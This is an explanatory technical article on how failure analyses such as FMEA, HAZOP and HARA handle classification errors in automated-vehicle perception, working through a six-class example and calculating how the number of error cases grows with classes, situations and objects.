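# Managing combinatorial explosion in the safety analysis of learned perception systems

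## Learned classifiers and the safety analyses applied to them

A safety analysis lists the ways a system can go wrong and the harm each could cause. The perception software of an automated vehicle turns camera, radar and laser data into a description of the surroundings. It can mistake almost any kind of object for any other, the wrong label can be vague or specific, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on speed, distance, road and weather. The number of combinations grows very fast, which engineers call a combinatorial explosion. Analysts shorten the list by grouping errors that lead to the same result, describing the world more coarsely, working backward from accidents, discarding cases, or covering only some combinations of factors. Any of these methods can hide an error that matters, so each needs a justification.

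### From sensor data to the planner

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides an automated driving system into perception, planning and control. Perception determines the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings, planning chooses what the vehicle will do, and control carries out the plan. A classifier is the part of perception that identifies the type of an object from sensor data, such as a pedestrian, truck or traffic cone.

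A learned classifier is trained on examples to tell a pedestrian from a cone, instead of following rules that someone wrote. Developers record sensor data in many driving situations, and human labellers mark what the recordings show. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters of a model, today usually a deep neural network, until its outputs agree with most of the labels. In the setting Czarnecki and Salay consider, learning then stops, and the finished model only interprets new data on the road.

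A classifier's output may go through a post-processing step before it reaches the planner. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes one that can suppress outputs for unfamiliar inputs, compare redundant calculations or check results for plausibility. The planner typically receives a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. It needs the class to predict how an object will move and to estimate how serious a collision would be. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may step out, while a cone will stay where it is. If a crouching child is listed as "debris", the planner will treat the child as debris.

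### Why no complete specification exists

A tester can check a conventional brake controller against a table that lists the correct pressure for each pedal position. Nobody can write such a table for an image classifier, because there are too many possible inputs. Even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible forms, and a vehicle camera produces far larger images in colour.

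A perception task is hard to specify fully in words. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person in the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. Any reader understands this definition, but it does not describe pixels, and two labellers may still disagree about a man standing astride a bicycle. Labelled examples take the place of a full specification, but they cover only part of the concept. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) add that the driving environment is also hard to describe fully. A description of an intersection's lights, signs, lanes and traffic participants may be enough for planning, but perception also depends on illumination, colour and texture, and the combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite. The environment also changes. When electric scooters appeared, many datasets contained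 none, and a detector trained on such data would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

Burton therefore replaces the complete specification with a contract. It consists of assumptions A about the operating conditions and guarantees G about the output. With M for the machine-learning system, the contract reads:

for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose to serve as a guarantee. Developers have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and under how much occlusion the system must detect one, and how many consecutive misclassifications it can tolerate before the vehicle acts unsafely. Even then nobody can prove the contract for all inputs, so Burton weakens it to a probability:

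P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable value.

A classifier's overall error probability is hard to estimate because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs on the road. A classifier might miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1 in 50 at night. If 5% of the pedestrians in a test set appear at night, the measured miss rate is about 0.2%. If a vehicle using the same classifier meets 40% of its pedestrians at night, its miss rate will be almost 0.9%, more than four times as high. An overall rate also counts every miss alike, whether the pedestrian was on the far pavement or directly in front of the bumper. Safety engineers therefore need a list of which errors occur and in which circumstances.

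### Classes, errors and situations in a small example

A class hierarchy is a tree of classes in which each class is a kind of the class above it. Classes with nothing below them are leaf classes, and a class that covers several others is a superclass. The hierarchy used throughout has six leaf classes under three superclasses:

| Superclass | Leaf classes |
|---|---|
| vulnerable road user | pedestrian, cyclist |
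| vehicle | car, truck |
| static object | cone, debris |

The root class, "something", includes every leaf class and superclass. The outcome is whatever the classifier reports, which may be a leaf class, a superclass, the root class or "nothing".

If the object is a pedestrian, the outcome "debris" is a misclassification. "Vehicle" is a superclass rather than a leaf class, but it is still a misclassification because a pedestrian is not a vehicle. "Vulnerable road user" is correct but less specific than the leaf class, so it is an under-classification, and "something" is the least specific under-classification. If the outcome is "nothing", the pedestrian is a missed object. A phantom object is the reverse error, in which the classifier reports a pedestrian on an empty road. Misperception is the wider term for any difference between the true state of the world and the state the planner receives,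 so it also includes a cyclist who is classified correctly but reported at the wrong distance or speed.

Four factors describe the situation in which an error occurs, with three values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| speed of the vehicle | low (up to 30 km/h), medium (30 to 70 km/h), high (above 70 km/h) |
| distance to the object | near (under 20 m), middle (20 to 60 m), far (over 60 m) |
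| road type | residential street, main road, motorway |
| visibility | clear, reduced (rain or dusk), poor (fog or darkness) |

Each case, or line of the analysis, combines a true class, an outcome and a situation. For example, one case is a nearby pedestrian reported as debris at medium speed on a main road in poor visibility. Changing the visibility to clear makes it a different case.

Many classification errors are harmless. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the classifier fails to recognise it, the vehicle may drive on. If the classifier mistakes it for a different sign that also orders a stop, the vehicle stops and the error has no consequence. Abrecht and colleagues follow the chain of causes in ISO 21448, one of three standards described below. A triggering condition, such as the unfamiliar sign, activates a weakness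 in the network, which produces a wrong output that may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. According to Burton, the outcome depends partly on post-processing, because an error becomes a safety-related failure only if the later steps do not compensate for it well enough.

### Four methods of analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the part to the accident. In the seven steps set out in VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, a team plans the analysis, breaks the system into elements and assigns functions to them. The team then lists the ways each function can fail, rates the risks, decides on countermeasures and documents the result. It rates each failure for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), commonly from 1 to 10, where a high D means that the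 failure would probably escape the checks made during development. A line for the example, with invented ratings, could look like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Present check | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the class of each object ahead | Pedestrian reported as debris | Planner expects no movement and passes close without slowing; vehicle strikes the pedestrian | Few training images of crouching people at night | Tests on night recordings | 10 | 4 | 6 |

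The severity of 10 assumes a certain speed. At walking pace the same failure might cause only a bruise, so a careful team would split the line by speed, and would have to do the same for every other confusion. Occurrence is hard to rate because software, as VDA notes in its chapter on event trees, lacks the reliable failure probabilities available for hardware. A classifier does have a measured error rate, but the rate depends on the mix of test data, as the day and night figures above show. VDA also warns that FMEA does not guarantee completeness, since it covers only the states and functions the team knows about at the time.

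In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team searches for failures systematically by applying guidewords, such as "no", "more" or "late", to one function at a time. For each deviation, the team asks whether it could happen and what would follow. For the function "report the objects ahead", "no" leads to a missed object and "more" to a phantom object. "Late" leads to an error that a list of class confusions would not contain, in which the classifier reports a pedestrian correctly but only after the vehicle is too close to brake in time.

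Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) covers the whole vehicle. The team combines a dangerous behaviour, such as failing to brake, with a driving situation and rates the combination on three scales. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation and does not include the classifier's error rate.

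A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D. Combinations below A are labelled QM, for quality management, because ordinary quality processes suffice. For ratings of 1 and above, the table's 36 entries follow the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. For example, if a driverless vehicle's failure to brake for a pedestrian on a main road is rated S3, E4 and C3, the sum is 10 and the level is D. If the team rates pedestrians on a motorway as E2, the sum for the same failure there is 8, which gives ASIL B. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that automation tends to raise levels because a human driver is less able to intervene.

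System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with how a system is controlled. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, the analyst models the controllers, actuators, sensors, human operators and surroundings, identifies unsafe control actions, derives constraints that rule them out, and then constructs scenarios in which they could still occur. In the example, an unsafe control action would be "the planner does not brake while a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path". Scenarios behind it include the classifier mistaking the pedestrian for debris and a brake actuator failing. The analyst considers classifier errors only in this last step, as possible causes of an action already identified as unsafe.

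### What the three standards require

ISO 26262, the older of the automotive standards, concerns functional safety. Its part on software, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and excludes their nominal performance. This exclusion matters a great deal for classifiers because they can fail dangerously while running exactly as trained, for example by missing a pedestrian in fog. The standard would treat a collision with that pedestrian as the result of a malfunction if a memory fault had corrupted the network's output.

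The requirements for safety analyses are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018). According to VDA, they include both inductive methods, such as FMEA, which work from causes to effects, and deductive methods, which trace a failure back to its causes. *Functional safety analysis*, a guide from the certification company UL, assigns inductive analysis to all ASILs and deductive analysis only to ASILs C and D. The 2018 texts of Parts 6 and 9 are second editions. ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024, so it remains current, but has marked it for revision. In March 2026, a new version of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, the vocabulary, was a working draft.

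The pedestrian in the fog falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers risk from functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Functional insufficiencies are gaps in the specification or performance of a system that is otherwise free of faults. Burton explains that developers must set quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal and derive validation targets from them. According to Abrecht and colleagues, developers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and monitor vehicles in the field for new risks.

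The two standards treat the same hazard differently in an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, which concerns a driver-assistance feature that allows hands-off driving only on motorways. Perception wrongly places the vehicle on the motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, and the system offers the feature to the driver, who accepts. The HARA rates the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and therefore give QM. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings call for an assessment of the residual risk because both are above zero. A team that had excluded every QM function from its analysis would have missed this hazard.

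ISO 21448:2022, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is the first edition of the standard and still the published one. ISO has marked it for revision and registered a project for a second edition that will replace it.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full International Standard, and was first published in December 2024. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level, where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 already govern it, and devotes a clause to the safety analysis of AI systems. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, that analysis aims to find faults and errors that could violate the safety requirements on the AI system, identify their causes, and support measures that prevent or mitigate them. ISO says this edition is due for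 revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for a new series of International Standards, with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and concepts and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* on general requirements.

Abbaspour and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and Bayesian networks as methods for safety analysis. All are general-purpose, and an analyst using FMEA or HAZOP must first decide what counts as one failure of a classifier.

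## How failure analyses list a classifier's errors

An FMEA of a classifier can give each confusion between a true class and an outcome its own row, or it can use a few broad failure types. ISO 21448 does not specify which approach to take. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) points out that the standard suggests searching a system's architecture for functional insufficiencies but offers no concrete method for the search and no detailed guidance on rating severity. Several published methods can fill this gap, and they differ mainly in what each row of the table represents.

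### One row for each confusion

Salay, Angus and Czarnecki introduced Classification Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (CFMEA), a form of FMEA for classifiers, in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (2019). They tried it in a driving case study with Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street scenes. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes CFMEA as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of automated vehicles.

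In an FMEA over the six-class hierarchy, an analyst first pairs each leaf class with every possible outcome. A pedestrian has eleven outcomes, of which only "pedestrian" is fully correct. The other ten are five wrong leaf classes, two wrong superclasses, two under-classifications and "nothing". For each of the ten, the analyst finds out how the planner would respond, compares this with its response to a correctly reported pedestrian, traces any difference to a possible injury, and then rates the row.

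The table below does this for four of the ten errors. The vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h on a main road in the dark, and the pedestrian is 40 m ahead and about to step off the kerb. The planner's responses and the ratings are invented.

| Outcome for a pedestrian | Planner's response | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vulnerable road user | Slows and leaves a wide gap | None | 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
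| cyclist | Expects movement along the road and brakes late | Injury at low speed | 5 | 8 | 6 | 240 |
| debris | Expects no movement and passes close without slowing | Pedestrian struck at full speed | 10 | 4 | 6 | 240 |
| nothing | Continues without slowing | Pedestrian struck at full speed | 10 | 6 | 3 | 180 |

The last column is the risk priority number. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) explains that a high number marks a failure that needs immediate attention. Here the product is the same for a confusion that causes minor injuries and one that is likely to kill, and it is lower for a missed pedestrian. A team that ranked rows by this number alone would work on the cyclist confusion before the missed pedestrian, so teams should also look at severity separately.

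A misclassification does no harm until the planner acts on it. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, note that the planner has to treat the perceived world as the truth because it has no other source to check it against. Even a correct planning algorithm can therefore behave dangerously. They say that a wrongly predicted path for a misclassified object was a factor in the official investigation of a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian.

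The effects depend on the planner, so the table is valid for only one version of the planner. If developers change how the vehicle passes debris, the team has to revisit every row in which the classifier mistakes another class for debris. The six-class example has five such rows in each situation, one for each of the other leaf classes.

The occurrence rating can come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier reported each outcome for each true class in a test. Suppose a test set contains 2,000 pedestrians. The classifier reports 1,880 of them correctly, 60 as cyclists, 36 as vulnerable road users, 20 as nothing and 4 as debris. The measured rate of pedestrians reported as debris is 0.2%, but with only four such errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.5%. If the team splits the pedestrian row by visibility, each new row may contain only one or two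 of these errors. The classifier's own confidence scores cannot make up for the missing data. Molloy and McDermid warn that a figure such as "93% certain that this is a pedestrian" often has no robust statistical basis.

*On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* identifies high similarity between target classes as one cause of misclassification and argues that developers must assess such causes. In the example, similarity would explain why the classifier mistakes pedestrians for cyclists fifteen times as often as for debris. Similarity does not indicate severity, however, since mistaking a pedestrian for debris does far more damage.

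How long an error lasts also affects the harm. If the camera delivers ten images a second, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m during one misclassified image and 28 m during twenty in a row. A planner that tracks objects over time may discard a single wrong "debris" label, but it will probably accept twenty in a row. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore define errors as sequences and sort the sequences into patterns. An analyst who adopts this definition must list at least a brief and a lasting version of each confusion, which lengthens the table again.

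Situations are harder to list than classes. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the difficulty in applying FMEA to a driverless vehicle as a whole is finding a complete, or at least representative, set of scenes in which to examine the effects. A hierarchy gives a finite list of classes, but no comparable list of scenes exists, so a table can include every confusion between classes and still omit a scene in which one of them causes a death.

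A classifier can also use FMEA ratings while it runs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines several networks that classify the same traffic sign. In soft voting, each network assigns a probability to every class, and the system adds up the probabilities for each class. The study uses FMEA to assess the safety risks and derive weights for the networks' outputs, then tests three-network systems on images altered to deceive them. In such a system, a severity rating that is too low affects the vehicle's decisions as well as the safety analysis.

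### Guidewords for perception

Molloy and McDermid instead adapt HAZOP. The chemical industry developed HAZOP to study flows through pipework by applying guidewords such as "more" and "less" to attributes such as volume and pressure. The method carried over to computer systems because engineers often describe them as flows of data. In 2022, Molloy and McDermid knew of no established hazard analysis method for complete perception systems based on machine learning.

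The analysis starts from hazards already identified for the whole vehicle and examines how perception could cause them. Its central concept is the hazardous internal system state, which arises when the system's model of its surroundings or its own condition differs significantly from reality. For example, the system may interpret an obstacle as drivable road.

The word "significantly" is necessary because every such model is slightly wrong, since sensors have limited resolution and processing takes time. A vehicle at 50 km/h moves almost 3 m during 0.2 seconds of processing. The analyst must decide how large a difference is dangerous, and the answer depends on speed and distance, as it does for a class confusion.

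For the whole vehicle, Molloy and McDermid illustrate the use of prompts with three simple ones:

- omission, such as a brake that stays off while the vehicle stands on a slope;
- commission, such as emergency braking with no obstacle ahead;
- incorrect action, such as too small a steering angle for a bend.

They consider commission the most likely of these examples to produce a requirement on perception, which would limit how often it may report objects that are not there.

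The same prompts apply to the function "report the objects ahead" in the six-class example. Omission gives a missed object, and commission gives a phantom object. "Incorrect" covers every other error, including all nine wrong or vague labels for a pedestrian, the corresponding labels for the other five classes, and wrong positions and speeds. This reduces a long table to three rows, but puts a pedestrian reported as debris in the same row as a truck reported as a car.

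Molloy and McDermid's method lets the analyst find errors that have nothing to do with object classes. They illustrate it with a partial analysis of an automated lane-keeping system, covering camera and radar. Such a system can leave its lane because it misreads the lane markings, and a table of confusions between pedestrians, trucks and cones would not include that error.

Analysts using the method also consider the surroundings and the known weaknesses of learned models. Molloy and McDermid list three sources of uncertainty: model fit (uncertainty inherent in the model), data quality (inputs recorded in poor conditions), and scope compliance (use outside the intended setting). A classifier might confuse crouching people with debris even in good light, only through a wet lens, or only in a country where people dress differently from those in the training images. These causes need different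 remedies, and recording them separately can recover some of the detail that a broad guideword loses.

### Failures in the development process

Schmitt and colleagues, who work at the automated-driving company Torc Robotics and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, use their ML FMEA to examine how a model is made. They adapt process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find weaknesses in production steps. They treat the model as the product and divide its development into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it and analyse feedback on it.

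Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), a presentation of the method, lists four parts for each entry: the function of the step, the way it can fail, the cause, and a best practice or mitigation. The team then rates each entry as in any other FMEA. Schmitt and colleagues supply a filled-in template for teams to adapt.

The analysis lists three potential failures for each of the first four steps. Data collection, for example, can yield too little data, data that does not match the request, or data that arrives so late that the seasons have changed. The suggested mitigations are sampling that includes rare events, automatic collection with monitoring, and limits on where and when to record. If all eleven steps had three failures each, the table would have 33 rows, regardless of how many classes the classifier distinguished.

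Machine-learning engineers already know most of these mitigations, but according to Schmitt and colleagues, they typically apply them when a model performs poorly rather than in advance for safety reasons. The standards leave room for a more systematic approach. An annex to ISO 21448 describes the need to analyse the offline training process, and ISO's technical report 5469 mentions FMEA at the process level but gives little guidance.

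Severity is difficult to rate in such a table. The harm from the failure "incomplete data collected" depends on what is missing from the training set. Missing photographs of cones in snow might cause some unnecessary braking, while missing photographs of crouching people at night might cause a death. To choose a number from 1 to 10, the team needs to know which classes the classifier could confuse because of the gap and how the planner would respond. This requires at least part of the class-by-class analysis that the shorter table seemed to make unnecessary.

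A classifier can also make dangerous errors when no step in the process has gone wrong. Even with ample, well-labelled data, a dark figure crouching 60 m away may look too much like a bin bag for any available model to tell them apart. Analysts can discover this by testing the finished model, but they will not predict it by reviewing the process.

### Limitations of the network as rows

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from five general limitations of deep neural networks. They often do poorly on data unlike their training data (lack of generalisation) and need a lot of computing power (lack of efficiency). Their reasoning is opaque (lack of explainability), they can report impossible things with high confidence, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air (lack of plausibility), and small changes to the input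 can cause errors (lack of robustness).

Pavlitska and colleagues analyse each limitation for safety using HARA and for security using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). TARA comes from the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 and rates an attack's impact and feasibility. Both analyses start from the same description of a camera-based perception module that passes a list of objects or a labelled image to the planner. The HARA produces safety goals, while the TARA produces security goals and decisions on how to treat each risk.

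The hazard table has five rows, one for each limitation. A separate table lists ten threat scenarios, and the final risk table rates nine of them: five as high risk, three as medium and one as low. In one high-risk scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network's output show an empty road. The impact is high because a crash may follow, and the feasibility is medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The low-risk scenario is a delay in the network's output, which Pavlitska and colleagues would accept and monitor.

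Analyzing safety and security together reveals causes of error that a safety analysis alone would probably miss. An attacker can exploit the same sensitivity to small changes that produces accidental errors. Pavlitska and colleagues judge that implausible outputs have a relatively low safety impact but pose a higher security risk, because somebody could provoke such outputs deliberately.

With only five rows, a single assumption can strongly affect the analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues consider vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 of the SAE scale of driving automation. At Level 3 a person must take over when prompted, while at Level 4 nobody has to. The row on implausible outputs has a controllability rating of C2 because the driver may regain control. The row on robustness has C3 because vehicles at Level 4 and above have no driver to fall back on. If the Level 4 assumption also applied to implausible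 outputs, their controllability rating would rise to C3, which can raise the ASIL by one level.

The row on explainability differs from the others because it does not describe an error. Opacity injures nobody directly, and Pavlitska and colleagues themselves call the limitation "not directly hazardous". It makes the errors in the other rows harder to find, which is a good reason to worry about them, but the analyst has no event whose severity and exposure could be measured.

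### What broad rows leave out

The pedestrian reported as debris appears in a different place in each analysis:

| Analysis | Starting point | What one row describes | Size | Where "pedestrian reported as debris" belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA over classes | Class hierarchy, planner's responses, test results | One true class with one outcome | 10 rows for the pedestrian, in one situation | In a row of its own |
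| HAZOP with the three simple prompts | Functions of the system | One deviation from a function | 3 rows for "report the objects ahead" | Under "incorrect" |
| ML FMEA | Eleven development steps | One way in which a step can fail | 3 failures in each of the first four steps | Under "incomplete data collected", if missing images caused it |
| HARA and TARA by Pavlitska and colleagues | Five limitations of neural networks | One hazard or one threat | 5 hazards and 9 rated threats | Under generalisation or robustness, depending on the cause |

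Only the FMEA over classes separates this error from harmless ones. Losing that distinction becomes serious when a team uses the table to check whether the system is improving. In the test of 2,000 pedestrians, the classifier reported 60 as cyclists and 4 as debris. Suppose that retraining cuts the cyclist errors to 20 but raises the debris errors to 12. A team with one row for "incorrect class" would see the total fall from 64 to 32 and conclude that the classifier had become twice as good, even though the confusion most likely to kill someone had become three times as common.

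Broad categories can also give a false impression of severity. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* describes an older scheme in which a complete and sudden failure is "catastrophic" and a partial and gradual one is "degraded". A classifier that mistakes one pedestrian for debris and gets everything else right has failed only partially, so its failure would not count as catastrophic under this scheme, even if the pedestrian died.

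A broad analysis produces broad requirements. To address lack of generalisation, Pavlitska and colleagues set the goal of reliable detection and classification in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. Like "detect a pedestrian in the road", this goal is too vague to test a classifier against. The row for a pedestrian reported as debris leads more directly to a requirement, such as a maximum rate for that confusion within 60 m at medium speed.

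A team can combine the approaches by using guidewords to look for kinds of error that a class table omits, such as late reports and misread lane markings, and then splitting "incorrect class" into individual confusions. A process FMEA can help the team find the causes of the worst confusions. The broad tables then supply rows for the detailed table but do not shorten it.

### Language models as aids

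Filling in a long table is tedious, but a language model can draft rows or sort them by apparent danger. The model may write a false row, for example by assuming that the planner stops for debris, or omit a row that matters. A reviewer can catch only the first kind of error by reading the drafted rows.

An FMEA over classes offers some protection against omissions. The hierarchy determines which pairs of true class and outcome must appear, so a short program can check that all ten errors for each leaf class are present. No such check exists for guidewords, where analysts have to imagine the deviations, or for the choice of situations, so omissions by a language model are hardest to notice there.

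Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model sorts rows. Suppose that 30 of 600 rows are dangerous. A model that marks every row as harmless is right 95% of the time but misses all 30. Another model finds 29 of the dangerous rows but also flags 59 harmless ones. It is right only 90% of the time, but it is far more useful because the team has just 88 rows to read and overlooks only one dangerous row. When testing such a tool, the team therefore needs to report the share of dangerous rows it missed, using an independent analysis to identify them.

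### Driving models that report no classes

Each of these analyses is harder to apply when a single network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands, because such an end-to-end model need not produce a list of objects. Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, writes a misperception as s → s′, where s is the true state of the world and s′ is the state that perception reports. An end-to-end model may not report s′. The pedestrian on the road then still has a true class, but there is no reported class, such as "debris", to enter in the outcome column.

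An analyst can fill that column with manoeuvres instead. For a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the outcomes might be that the vehicle brakes in time, brakes too late, does not brake, or swerves into the next lane. The prompts that Molloy and McDermid apply to the whole vehicle (omission, commission and incorrect action) suit such a table well because they describe driving rather than classes. The analyst also no longer has to predict how a separate planner will respond to each label.

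Without a reported class, engineers lose the explanation for a failure. If the vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian, the network may not have detected the person, or it may have detected them and still produced a bad path. More images of pedestrians could help with the first fault, and better examples of braking with the second. In a modular system, engineers could look up the reported class to see which fault had occurred.

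The two methods that start from the network rather than its classes are easier to apply to end-to-end models. Data collection can fail in the same ways for these models, so most of the ML FMEA still applies. Parts of the assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues also remain valid, since an end-to-end network can be too slow or fail in unfamiliar conditions. However, four of their ten threat scenarios concern the outputs that perception passes to the planner, and a network without this interface would need new scenarios.

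Developers can also train an end-to-end network to output object labels alongside its path. Engineers can then build a confusion matrix again, but the path might not depend on the labels. The network may label a pedestrian correctly and still not brake, or label her as debris and brake. Before using the labels in a safety analysis, engineers would have to show that label errors correlate with driving errors.

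## How the number of cases grows

A class-by-class FMEA needs ten rows for the pedestrian in a single situation. The full table for the six-class example also needs rows for the other five leaf classes, for phantom objects on an empty road, and for every other combination of speed, distance, road type and visibility. One formula gives the number of errors at each stage. If there are T true states and R possible reports, and exactly one report is fully correct for each true state, then

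number of errors = T × (R − 1).

### One object in one situation

A flat classifier, which has no superclasses, can report any of its n classes. T and R both equal n, so there are n(n − 1) possible confusions. Doubling n roughly quadruples the number of confusions.

A class hierarchy adds reports but no true states, since every real object belongs to a leaf class. Suppose that the tree is balanced and every class above the leaves has b subclasses. It then has n leaf classes, n/b classes one level up, n/b² above those, and so on up to the root. These add up to (bn − 1)/(b − 1) possible reports. Subtracting the correct one and multiplying by n gives

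n(n − 1) × b/(b − 1)

outcomes that are wrong or less specific than the leaf class. The factor b/(b − 1) is 2 when every superclass splits in two, and it falls towards 1 as the number of branches rises. Eight classes in a two-way tree have 112 such outcomes, compared with 56 confusions in a flat list. An unbalanced tree cannot exceed this factor of 2 if every superclass has at least two subclasses, because a tree with n leaves then has at most n − 1 other nodes. For one object, the hierarchy therefore at most doubles the list.

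The running example has seven true states, because the road may also be empty. It has eleven possible reports: six leaf classes, three superclasses, the root and "nothing". This makes 77 pairs of true state and report, of which 7 are correct and 70 are errors:

| Error | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong leaf class | 6 × 5 | 30 |
| Wrong superclass | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| Under-classification | 6 × 2 | 12 |
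| Missed object | 6 × 1 | 6 |
| Phantom object | 1 × 10 | 10 |

Real class lists are longer. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 classes in eight categories. It excludes the rarest classes from scoring, which leaves 19 classes and 19 × 18 = 342 confusions. It also excludes the category "void", which leaves seven categories: flat, construction, nature, vehicle, sky, object and human. A classifier that could report a category instead of a class would produce more pairs. "Sky" is the only class in its category, so reporting that category is the same as reporting the class. The other six categories add 19 × 6 = 114 pairs, which brings the total to 456, a third more than with classes alone.

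Mapillary Vistas, a larger collection of street scenes, has 66 classes according to *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020). That is about three and a half times the number scored in Cityscapes, but there are 66 × 65 = 4,290 possible confusions of one class with another, more than twelve times as many.

Some classifiers report a set of candidate classes, such as "pedestrian or debris", when they cannot identify a single class. With n classes there are 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, so the six leaf classes allow 63 reports, compared with ten in the hierarchy. For a pedestrian, one of the 63 is exact, 31 include "pedestrian" along with other classes, and 31 leave it out. The 19 Cityscapes classes would allow 524,287 sets and, across all true classes, almost 10 million inexact outcomes. A tree allows only a few of these sets, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", labelled "vulnerable road user".

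### Situations

Each factor multiplies the number of situations by the number of values it can take. The example has four factors with three values each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 situations and 70 × 81 = 5,670 cases. A fifth factor with three values, such as the state of the road surface, would raise the total to 17,010 cases.

Four factors are few by industrial standards. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nine factors to describe the situations in its collection of industrial hazard analyses: manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, traffic participant, driver occupancy, the vehicle's own speed, the other party's speed and their relative position. If each factor had only three values, there would be 19,683 situations, and the 70 errors in the example would produce nearly 1.4 million cases.

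### Several objects, attributes and images

The planner's list can contain many objects, and each entry has attributes besides its class. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) gives the example of a road user whose speed is underestimated.

Suppose the classifier also reports where an object is relative to the vehicle's path. Position has its own small hierarchy, with three specific positions (in the path, to its left and to its right) and two vaguer reports ("beside the path" and "somewhere ahead"). Six classes in three positions, plus the empty road, make 19 true states. Ten class reports combined with five position reports, plus "nothing", make 51 reports. The number of errors rises from 70 to 19 × 50 = 950.

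With two objects, both T and R are squared. There are 49 true states and 121 reports, and 120 of those reports are wrong for any given state, so there are 49 × 120 = 5,880 joint errors. In 980 of them the classifier is wrong about one object only, and in the other 4,900 it is wrong about both. Over 81 situations this makes 476,280 cases if both objects are at the same distance. If each has its own distance, there are 243 situations and more than 1.4 million cases. Ignoring which object is on the left and which on the right would reduce the 5,880 joint errors only to 2,975.

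The same calculation applies to successive images of one object. If its true class stays the same, T remains 7 while R becomes 11 × 11 × 11 for three images. The table compares these extensions, each applied separately to the basic example:

| What the classifier reports | T | R | Errors | Cases in 81 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, one image | 7 | 11 | 70 | 5,670 |
| A set of leaf classes, or nothing | 7 | 64 | 441 | 35,721 |
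| Class and position | 19 | 51 | 950 | 76,950 |
| Two objects | 49 | 121 | 5,880 | 476,280 |
| One object in three images | 7 | 1,331 | 9,310 | 754,110 |
| Three objects | 343 | 1,331 | 456,190 | 36,951,390 |

Real streets contain far more than three objects. Cordts and colleagues counted an average of 7.0 humans and 11.8 vehicles per image in Cityscapes. With 19 objects and the same classes as in the example, about 7 × 10^35 joint errors would be possible. Even for a single object, about 180 billion would be possible across ten images, or one second of video at ten images a second.

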